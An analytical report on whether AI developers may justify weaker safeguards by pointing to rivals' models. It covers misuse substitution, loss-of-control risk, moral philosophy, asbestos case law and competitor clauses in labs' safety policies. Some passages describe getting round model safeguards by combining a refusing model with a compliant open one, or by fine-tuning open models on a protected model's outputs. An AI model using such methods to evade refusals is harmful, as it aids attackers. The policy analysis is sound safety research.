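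The choice of comparison model can matter even more. On Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost 48 points better than the company's previous model but almost 5 points worse than DeepSeek's. A developer could cite whichever figure suits its argument. Requiring developers to name the comparison models before testing, and to include the strongest open-weight model for each danger, would make this harder.

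Even a fair comparison of scores does not measure how much the models would help a real attacker. No one was defending the simulated networks in AISI's July tests, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so of two models that did equally well, one might still have been much better at avoiding detection. In biology, the trials with novices showed that a model can be very good at answering questions but much less useful in a laboratory.

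Scores also leave out price. At advertised prices, AISI's longest attack runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in a single run, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

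## When availability elsewhere cancels added risk, and when it does not

Suppose a developer has properly established that a free open-weight model is exactly as capable as its own model and has no working safeguards. The developer's safeguards then make the least difference against deliberate misuse, because an attacker who meets a refusal can try another model. They make much more difference for accidents and loss of control.

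### What attackers would have to know and do

Williams and colleagues list three conditions needed for misuse risk to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

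Attackers may not know which model would help them most, since information about dangerous capabilities isn't always public, so they may use the one they have heard of. If that model has good safeguards, some attackers will fail and give up, even though a lesser-known model with no safeguards is available. A developer that publicly cites a rival's dangerous model as its reason for weakening a safeguard also tells those attackers about the rival's model.

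Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a website to an open-weight model can require suitable hardware and some technical skill. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people switched to the open model after a refusal, and the safeguard stopped the other 30.

But those 30 are unlikely to be the most dangerous attackers. If ten skilled attackers among the 100 account for 90% of the expected harm, and all ten switch, the safeguard prevents only about 3% of the expected harm. The availability argument is therefore strong when the danger comes mainly from skilled attackers, and weaker when it comes from novices, who are the least likely to find and run an unfamiliar model. Several companies' weapons thresholds cover people with only basic technical training, so the argument is weakest for some of the people those thresholds were written for.

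### Using two models together

The third condition fails if two models have different strengths. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker open models that mostly did not. One pair succeeded 43% of the time on a test of writing deliberately insecure code, although neither model managed more than about 3% alone. The tasks were artificial and another AI model graded the answers, but grading errors can't easily explain such a large difference.

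Williams and colleagues cite this study in support of their third condition, but it doesn't quite test that condition, which concerns two equally capable models without safeguards. Jones and colleagues combined a strong model that refused with a weak one that complied. They also found that the combination tended to add less when the open model was already fairly good at the task. One open model that succeeded about 25% of the time alone reached only 31% with the best closed model. An attacker who already has an excellent unprotected model may gain little from a second one, unless the two are good at different things.

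The study is more troubling for a developer that keeps its safeguards. The capable model contributed to the harm without producing anything harmful, so a model that refuses every dangerous request can still have a marginal risk well above zero. That risk can also rise after release, whenever someone publishes an open model that works well with the developer's model, so Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

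*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on a protected model's outputs can make the open model more dangerous. In hazardous chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model, and more capable protected models had a larger effect. A developer that cites a capable open model as its baseline may therefore have contributed to that model's capabilities.

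### Losing sight of the attacker

When an attacker leaves a company's service for an open model, the company can no longer see what the attacker is doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that open weights let people misuse AI without oversight, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to "unmonitorable misuse". Police might still notice an attacker buying materials, but they would not have the attacker's conversations with the model.

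At first sight, this is an argument against refusing. On these invented figures, if a company helped all 100 attackers but its monitoring led to the arrest of half of them in time, 50 would remain at large. If it refused them all, 70 would get help from the open model in private.

But a company can notice a request without answering it. If it refuses all 100 people and still identifies half of them from their requests, only about 35 get help from the open model without being identified. Refusing and monitoring together work better than either alone, so the loss of detection is a good reason to keep monitoring people who ask for dangerous help, but not to start helping them.

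The figure of one half is probably generous, because a careful attacker would avoid a monitored service from the start. The company's safeguards and monitoring make little difference to such a person. Monitoring probably catches the same sort of people who would have given up after a refusal.

### Accidents and loss of control

A careless rival doesn't protect a developer's own users from accidents, because someone who asks a chatbot for health advice isn't looking for a dangerous answer and won't go to another company to get one. Williams and colleagues give as examples bad medical advice, assistance with suicide, and the worsening of delusions known as "AI psychosis". All of these are likely to increase as more people use a poorly protected model.

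Suppose a small company's chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. With 10 million users, it harms 100 people a year. A larger company with 200 million users then removes its safeguards, and its chatbot begins harming users at the same rate, which adds another 2,000 people a year. The larger company could truthfully say that an equally dangerous chatbot was already available, but removing its safeguards still increased the number of people harmed.

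Some substitution happens even here, because irritating safeguards can drive users away. Suppose the larger company's safeguards prevented all 2,000 injuries among its own users but sent 10 million of them to the small company, where 100 would be injured. The safeguards would still prevent 1,900 injuries overall. A developer using availability as a defence would have to show that nearly all of its users would leave.

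Loss of control is different again, because the danger comes from the AI system itself, so each additional system adds to the risk. Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model roughly doubles the risk, to 1.99% if the two chances are independent. The systems could also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

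An attacker needs only one good model, so a second may add little to the risk of misuse. But a second AI system that could escape human control adds almost as much risk as the first, as long as each system's chance of escaping is small and independent of the other's. So even if a developer has good evidence that attackers can get similar help with weapons elsewhere, it can't use that evidence to argue that its model adds little risk of loss of control.

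### Three developers and one catastrophe

When the individual chances are large, though, the last system can add very little to the risk of losing control. In the earlier example, each of three developers had an 80% chance of building a lethal AI, and the first one built had a 10% chance of being safe. The example assumes that the first system decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent anyone from building a dangerous one later.

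With three developers, the chance that all fail to build the system is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 99.2%, and multiplying that by 90% gives a total risk of 89.28%.

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

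The same calculation applies to all three developers, so each can say that it adds only 2.88 points. If any one developer stopped, the risk would fall from 89.28% to 86.4%. The three contributions add up to 8.64 points, so no developer's marginal calculation includes the remaining 80-plus points of risk. If all three stopped, all 89.28 points would disappear.

The catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning it has more than enough causes. Each cause can look unimportant because the others would have been sufficient without it. The effect of an agreement can then be much larger than the sum of the individual effects. If two of the three developers stopped together, the risk would fall by 17.28 points, three times the sum of the 2.88-point reductions from each stopping alone.

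Even so, 2.88 points is small only in comparison with 89.28. A 2.88% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 230 million expected deaths, which a developer should find unacceptable even if it considers only its own marginal contribution. The developer's argument depends on treating a small fraction of the total risk as a small risk.

The result also depends on the developers succeeding or failing independently. But they use similar methods, so if one finds a way to build such a system, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, they all succeed or all fail together, and the total risk is 72% whether there are one, two or three of them. Similarly, if two AI systems each have a 1% chance of escaping control and share the same hidden flaw, the chance that at least one escapes may be 1% instead of 1.99%.

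When systems' failures are correlated, each additional developer appears to add less risk, but the correlation does not make the world safe. It can also make the harm worse, because a shared flaw could cause many systems to fail at once.

But the calculation leaves out how developers affect one another. If the third developer's arrival made the others hurry, and this cut the chance of a safe system from 10% to 5%, the total risk would be 94.24%, and the third developer would have added 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88. An honest estimate of a developer's marginal risk has to include how its competitors respond.

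### Whether "someone else would have done it" is an excuse

Critics of marginal-risk arguments sometimes draw an analogy to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. If a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, the existence of another equally careless laboratory does not excuse it.

This is right, but it doesn't show that marginal reasoning is flawed. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two together have a 21.4% chance. The second adds ten percentage points, so a correct marginal calculation already gives enough reason to reject it. The analogy fits loss of control well but misuse poorly, because in misuse the second model may add very little risk.

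One way to handle the harder case is to divide the total harm among everyone involved, which would make each of the three developers responsible for a third of the 89.28 points. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this way of counting. He imagined a hundred trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten others alone. If that person stays, their share of the rescue is 20 lives, which seems better than saving ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so staying saves no additional lives, and the ten others die.

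So far, Parfit supports a developer that asks what difference its own decision makes, but he didn't think this was all that mattered. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, neither has made a difference, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. He held responsible the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

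Two companies that release equally dangerous models on the same day are in much the same position as the two shooters. A company that weakens its safeguards only because a rival has already done so may have a better defence. In another of Parfit's cases, a man gives someone a poison that will kill them painfully within minutes. A second man can save another person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit blamed only the poisoner, because the second man would not have killed the victim if the poisoner hadn't acted first.

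A company that follows its rival in removing safeguards could compare itself to the second man. The comparison works only if the company would otherwise have kept its safeguards, and if removing them leaves nobody worse off. The second condition will often be false, because many attackers might not switch to the rival's model and many users might be harmed by accident. The second man also had a very good reason for what he did, much better than saving money on safeguards.

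Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argued that people never need to appeal to what they do together, because the likely effects of single acts are enough. If two people can improve the outcome only by acting together, each should usually try, because trying helps if the other person also tries and does no harm otherwise.

This means that if two companies have unprotected models, each should add safeguards if there is any chance that the other will too. But safeguards can be expensive and may block some legitimate uses. If only one company adds them, it may accept these drawbacks without preventing much harm. Parfit pointed out that even a small drawback of this kind creates a coordination problem, because each side has to predict what the other will do. Several companies' rules allow them to weaken safeguards after a rival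 does, but if two companies each wait for the other to strengthen safeguards, they might never do so.

### The best case for replaceability

The best defence of "someone else would have done it" comes from the ethics of choosing a career. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, considers an altruistic graduate who could take a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and give much of the salary to charity. If she turns it down, someone else will take it and produce at least as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people her donations help are better off. If the victims of climate change knew this, they would ask her to take the job.

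A developer can make the same argument about a model if every attacker would otherwise use an equally good open one. Potential victims would lose nothing from the model's release and might gain from better medicine or better defences against attacks, so they too should want it. A critic who accepts these facts but still objects has to explain who the objection would protect.

MacAskill supports the argument with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can save 19 people by killing one person who would have died anyway. Williams used the example to criticise utilitarianism, but still thought Jim should probably do it. MacAskill also mentions Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Most people admire Schindler, who used the money to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

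The most important difference between a job and an AI model is that a job is a single vacancy. If the graduate doesn't fill it, someone else will, and the company employs one engineer either way. When a developer releases a model, its rival's model remains available, so there are now two models, with two sets of users and two chances of losing control. One model replaces the other only when an attacker switches between them, so the argument from availability elsewhere can be no stronger than the evidence that attackers would switch.

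Schindler did less harm than his replacement would have done. A developer could use his example to justify competing with careless rivals while keeping better safeguards than theirs, but not to justify lowering its safeguards to match theirs.

Working out what would otherwise have happened is complicated even for jobs. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the person who replaces you leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on. Similarly, if a developer withdraws a model, its customers and their money go to other companies, which may use the money to build something more dangerous. Releasing the model may draw money away from those companies. These effects could favour either decision, and comparing the developer's model with a competitor's wouldn't reveal them.

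MacAskill didn't extend the argument to what he called reprehensible careers, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard, partly because the moral reasons against them are much stronger. He didn't say whether this exclusion would cover someone who sells a product that could help to kill millions of people.

People may also claim that an act makes no difference when it does. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who accepted that if an act truly makes no difference, its consequences don't make it wrong. But he warned that acts that seem to make no difference often have further effects that people overlook, and that believing in this excuse could lead people to rationalise terrible behaviour. A company that would profit from a release could easily make this mistake.

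### Asbestos and the law of causation

Courts face a version of the same excuse. In most negligence cases, a victim must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. If any one mine had protected its workers, this worker would still have been exposed at the other four and become ill. Each mine could therefore escape liability under the "but for" test, even though together they caused the disease. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold each mine liable anyway.

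In the leading English case, the House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos dust in more than one job and couldn't prove which job had caused their mesothelioma. According to Watthey (2003), the court ruled that a worker in this position may still have a claim. The problem was slightly different from the one in the five mines example, because the workers lacked evidence about which employer was the cause, while in the mines example everybody knows what happened and the difficulty is that there were too many causes.

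*Fairchild* is therefore most relevant when investigators know that an attacker used one of several AI models but can't tell which. It is less relevant if they know which model it was and its developer argues that another would have worked just as well. Neither *Fairchild* nor the example of the mines settles whether a court should accept that defence, because it depends on what the attacker would have done instead.

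English courts have also kept the exception narrow. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords noted that judges had narrowly rejected an attempt to make doctors liable in general for increasing the chance of a bad outcome. The UK Supreme Court later called the exception a "special rule" that the Lords had created because of unusual features of the disease. The employers in *Fairchild* had also breached a duty to protect their workers. Someone suing an AI developer would first have to show that the developer owed a similar duty to the victims of an attack and had breached it.

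If a court did find such a duty, a developer that had weakened its safeguards to match a rival's could be in a worse position than one that never had any. Williams and colleagues point out that the developer acknowledged the risk when it adopted the safeguards, so it could hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

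## Company rules that depend on what competitors do

A competitor clause is a provision in a developer's published policy that allows it to weaken its safeguards because a rival has weak ones. A complete clause has four parts: a trigger (what the rival must have done), a standard of evidence (how sure the company must be that the rival did it), a permitted change, and a duty to disclose the change. Most published clauses lack at least one of these.

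### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 contains the fullest version of such a rule. The rule applies when another developer of advanced AI develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability would create an unprecedented kind of threat.

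OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened before it lowers the safeguards it requires, and it may lower them only in the same area of capability. A rival's poorly safeguarded biology model, for example, would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

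The trigger is broad because "develop or release" covers a model that a rival has built but that nobody outside that company can use. Such a model doesn't help attackers, so the condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is a weak limit by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 10%, OpenAI could drop to 20% and still keep the promise. The main limit is therefore the condition about overall risk, but OpenAI doesn't specify how large an increase in risk would be "meaningful".

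OpenAI also takes rivals into account outside the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence about their safeguards. For this decision, the framework doesn't require rigorous confirmation or a public acknowledgement, and it assigns the baseline no specific weight. A rival's release could therefore affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient, even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause.

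### Where other companies make the comparison

Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, had no competitor clause. In the second, from February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, that sentence covered every protective measure in the document. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind removed it in September 2025. The September version lets the company adjust its security levels if publicly available models are about as capable and less secure, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

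Google DeepMind narrowed the wording in the September version but kept the reasoning behind the old sentence, that certain protective measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The company could use that argument to justify weaker safeguards against misuse too, although the new wording explicitly permits this only for security.

The table compares the passages that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025.

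| Policy | What a rival has to do | Evidence required | What the company may change | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Safeguards in the same area | Public acknowledgement, with supporting information |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | None stated | Required safeguards | Acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI |
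| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Make a similar model publicly available with weaker security | None stated | Security levels | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Offer a model that would enable the same catastrophe | None stated | Whether its own model counts as critical | None stated |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Publish open weights that give similar help | None stated | How dangerous it rates its own model | None stated |
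| Amazon, February 2025 | Possibly, offer a tool that gives similar help | None stated | Whether its own model crosses the threshold | None stated |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses apply to models they have already judged dangerous. To use its clause, either company would have to decide to weaken a safeguard, and could be asked to defend that decision. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider competitors' models earlier, when they decide whether their own model is dangerous. Meta's critical threshold covers only a catastrophe that its model would "uniquely enable", so if a rival has an equivalent model, Meta's may not meet the threshold. Meta would then have no safeguard to weaken and no change to announce. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice than OpenAI's use of its clause.

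The companies' policies also affect each other. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, which may make it more willing to release models with weaker safeguards. Other companies may then use Meta's model as their baseline, even though they never agreed that its benefits were worth the risk.

### Anthropic's exception, 2023 to 2025

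Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government authorities. The example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, in a situation where AI could help prevent that catastrophe.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause, which it kept through the May 2025 version. The clause applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in response. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to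 regulate.

Anthropic's reason for the exception had changed. In 2023, it would have taken a risk to stop somebody else's catastrophe, whereas by 2024 it would have lowered its safeguards because they no longer made much difference, and left reducing the danger to the government. Its 2024 clause was also looser than the one OpenAI adopted six months later, because Anthropic could act on a forecast, didn't have to confirm anything rigorously, and didn't promise to stay safer than the rival.

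### Version 3 and the end of the unconditional promise

The May 2025 policy still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It now says it made the commitment "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is true of the main commitment but omits the exception, which had allowed Anthropic to take other developers into account since October 2024.

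Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, the two are similar. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. The previous policy would have let the company lower those protections in response to a rival, so version 3 is stricter on this point.

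The gap is wider for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to extend protections of about the same strength to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that neither using a model nor stealing one would make even a well-funded group significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding RAND standard. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

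Under the recommendations, the developer of a model that can automate research should have security that holds against the strongest plausible thief who isn't bound by a credible safety regime. Developers bound by such a regime need not treat each other as threats. In this respect, a reckless rival would be a reason for more protection, because it might steal the model.

An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

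- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
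- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protective measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These commitments reverse the older clause. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless a careless rival gave it a reason to lower them. Under the appendix, it must meet the higher standard only if it is well ahead or if all its rivals are careful. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors each have a highly capable model, and two of the competitors can show that theirs are safe but the third can't. Neither of the first two commitments applies, because Anthropic isn't well ahead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic could still choose to delay, and it promises in the policy to "strongly consider" a pause even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

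Anthropic's internal model, Model 2, shows how far these commitments may be from applying. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) reported that it appeared more powerful than Anthropic's best released model. Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test of whether a model can find the cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. It judged that Model 2 had not crossed the automated-research threshold, so the first commitment didn't apply, however large its lead was.

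### What Anthropic must do when it relies on marginal risk

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must analyse absolute risk, acknowledge when it is significant, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic has to disclose four more things if it determines that the industry-wide risk from AI systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk:

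1. What it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, now and in the future.
2. How those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk.
3. The benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones.
4. What it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. The Trust is a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors. No revision up to version 3.4 (July 2026) lists a change to these requirements.

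This is more demanding than OpenAI's clause, which doesn't specify who would approve an adjustment. Normally OpenAI's executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. But several of Anthropic's requirements depend on its own judgement. The four disclosures apply only if a marginal argument is part of the justification, and the extra approval only if it is a "major" part, a term the policy doesn't define. If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is not high, it doesn't have to make the four disclosures.

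A marginal argument doesn't automatically lead to an outside review either. Anthropic must commission one if a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits information readers would need to judge the overall risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

### Absolute and marginal risk in the two Risk Reports

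Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It measures marginal risk against other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk that the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

Suppose four of five developers are careful and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, while the fifth is careless and adds 2 points. The actual total is 2.4%. Under Anthropic's definition, a careful developer would report 0.5%, which is what the total would be if all five were like it. The careless developer would have to report 10%.

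This is a good test of a company's own conduct. A developer can't improve its result by pointing to a careless rival, and it can't dismiss its own risk as a small part of a large total, because it has to multiply that risk across the industry. But the result may be far from the risk people actually face. In the example, a careful developer could correctly report an "absolute" risk of 0.5% when the actual risk was almost five times as high.

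The same ambiguity affects the four disclosures. Anthropic has to make them if the risk from "AI systems such as ours" is high across the industry. If it used the definition in its Risk Report, one reckless competitor could make the world much more dangerous without triggering the requirement, even though that is when a marginal argument would be most tempting. The policy would be clearer if it referred to the actual total risk.

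In February, Anthropic rated the marginal risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". It added that it believed the same rating held for absolute risk, so it was not using other companies' risks to excuse its own. One label can cover both risks because neither has a number. If five similar companies each posed a small, independent risk, the industry-wide risk would be about five times one company's, and "very low" could describe either. The February report rated the risk from automated research "very low", from ordinary chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and from novel ones "low" with substantial uncertainty.

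The August report covered the period up to July 15. Mowshowitz notes that it again discusses both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that its models pursue harmful aims of their own, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also rated automated research "low", with less confidence than before. For biological and chemical weapons, it decided that its February rating of "very low" should have been "low".

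In the August report, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given group would try to develop a novel weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody would then use the weapon or release it by accident. It treated a total of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate. Mowshowitz thought several of these figures were too low. As Mowshowitz reports them, the figures give the chance of a catastrophe but not how much of that chance would be due to Claude.

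Neither report seems to have needed a marginal argument, since Anthropic rated every danger low. As late as July 2026, its policy stated that the situation it was preparing for, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic had given up its unconditional promise before any rival's conduct forced it to. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. The passages quoted from the other four companies contain no such promise, so those companies could let a rival's model affect a decision without the public finding out.

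### The collective-action defence

Anthropic justifies version 3 as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each developer can do little alone but all would be better off if they acted together. The total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped to build better safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. The one that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. The world could end up more dangerous than if that developer had continued.

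Williams and colleagues mention the concern that stricter safeguards may put a company at a disadvantage, especially in what Holden Karnofsky called a "high-stakes, global technology race" in a 2024 essay on AI safety commitments. None of the six policies gives this disadvantage as a reason. Williams and colleagues add that safety can also be an advantage, because it attracts customers and staff, prepares a company for regulation and protects its reputation after an accident.

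The defence is strongest for precautions that would force a company to stop for a long time, such as security good enough to resist the most capable governments. A company that stopped alone might fall so far behind that its example no longer mattered. But a company can filter weapons-related requests while continuing to compete, so the argument gives it little reason to remove those filters. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference by keeping the weapons filters unconditionally and making the more burdensome precautions depend on what competitors do.

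The defence also assumes that a careful developer makes the race safer by staying in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk is 1% with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic should stay if its absence would raise the risk to 1.2% by leaving the field to more careless companies, but go if its absence would lower the risk to 0.8% because its presence is making everyone else hurry. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic concedes some of the second effect in its August report. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, other developers train their models on Claude's answers, use Claude in their own research and learn from Anthropic's work, and Anthropic's success attracts investment to the field. Anthropic still concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test.

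The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Williams and colleagues work, had mixed views of version 3. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judged that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything comparable. GovAI thinks that whether version 3 does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how those companies react.

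### What a company can know about its rivals

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. The third step depends on what attackers and ordinary users would do. Williams and colleagues found that the companies' policies don't explain how to carry out any of the steps.

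A company could think each step likely to be right and still be wrong more often than not when it lowered its safeguards. Suppose it is 80% sure of the first step, 80% sure of the second and 70% sure of the third. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 45% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7).

Even a company can be wrong about its own safeguards for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for eleven months for a large group of outside contractors. Mowshowitz puts the group at about 50,000 people and explains that their conversations carried a label meant for internal use. Anthropic had full access to its own systems, but a competitor would have had only the published description of the filters and whatever it could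 learn as a customer, and would probably have believed that the filters were working.

In that case, the mistake would have led a competitor to think Anthropic's safeguards were better than they were, and so to keep its own. The dangerous mistakes are the opposite ones, in which a company overestimates how capable a rival's model is or underestimates the rival's safeguards.

Under OpenAI's clause, uncertainty should lead to caution, because OpenAI can't lower a safeguard until it has confirmed the facts. Uncertainty can have the opposite effect under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, because its two commitments to delay apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. If it can't tell how careful they are, the commitments don't bind it. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little to tell whether a commitment applies, and says it will use its best judgement.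 It hopes such commitments will help developers avoid a race to the bottom. Competitors can reduce the uncertainty by publishing evidence that their models are safe.

### The incentive to find a small increase

A company can save money and release sooner if it finds that lowering its safeguards would add little risk, but has to keep paying for them if it finds that the added risk would be large. The company that benefits from the first finding also does the assessment and decides what counts as "small" (Anthropic's word in the 2024 clause) or "meaningful" (OpenAI's).

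This can matter even if everyone is honest. If ten analysts estimated the added risk and their answers ranged from negligible to serious, executives in a hurry would probably find the lower estimates more convincing.

An outside reviewer has already disagreed with one of Anthropic's favourable ratings, although that rating didn't depend on a competitor clause. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research, one covering the original text and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR had seen unpublished material from Anthropic, so lack of access probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

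An assessment of marginal risk would be harder to review. METR could ask Anthropic for evidence about Anthropic's own models, but a reviewer checking a claim about a competitor's safeguards would also need the competitor's cooperation. The competitor would have little reason to help a rival prove that the competitor's own safeguards were worse.

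## How accepted risk can rise with each release

Total risk can rise year after year even if every developer assesses its models honestly, stays within its own limit and never relaxes a safeguard to match a rival's. This is because each released model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Let R₀ be the yearly risk today, Rₙ the risk after n more releases, and d the largest increase that developers tolerate. A developer may release the nth model if

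Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁ ≤ d

If every release uses its full allowance, then

Rₙ = R₀ + n × d

In the earlier invented example, the yearly risk was 1.0% and the developer tolerated an increase of 0.2 percentage points. Ten such increases would raise the risk to 3%, and fifty would raise it to 11%, yet each developer would be right that its own model had stayed within the limit. This process is called a ratchet, after a mechanism that turns in only one direction.

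If developers set the limit on the risk each release may add as a percentage of the current risk, the permitted increase gets larger as the risk grows. For example, if ten developers each release one model a month and each model raises the risk by 1%, they will have released 120 models after a year, and the risk will be 1.01¹²⁰, or about 3.3, times its starting level.

| Releases so far | Risk compared with the start | Rise from the latest release | Rise since the start | Verdict with a fixed baseline and a 10% limit |
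|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times | 1% | 1% | Pass |
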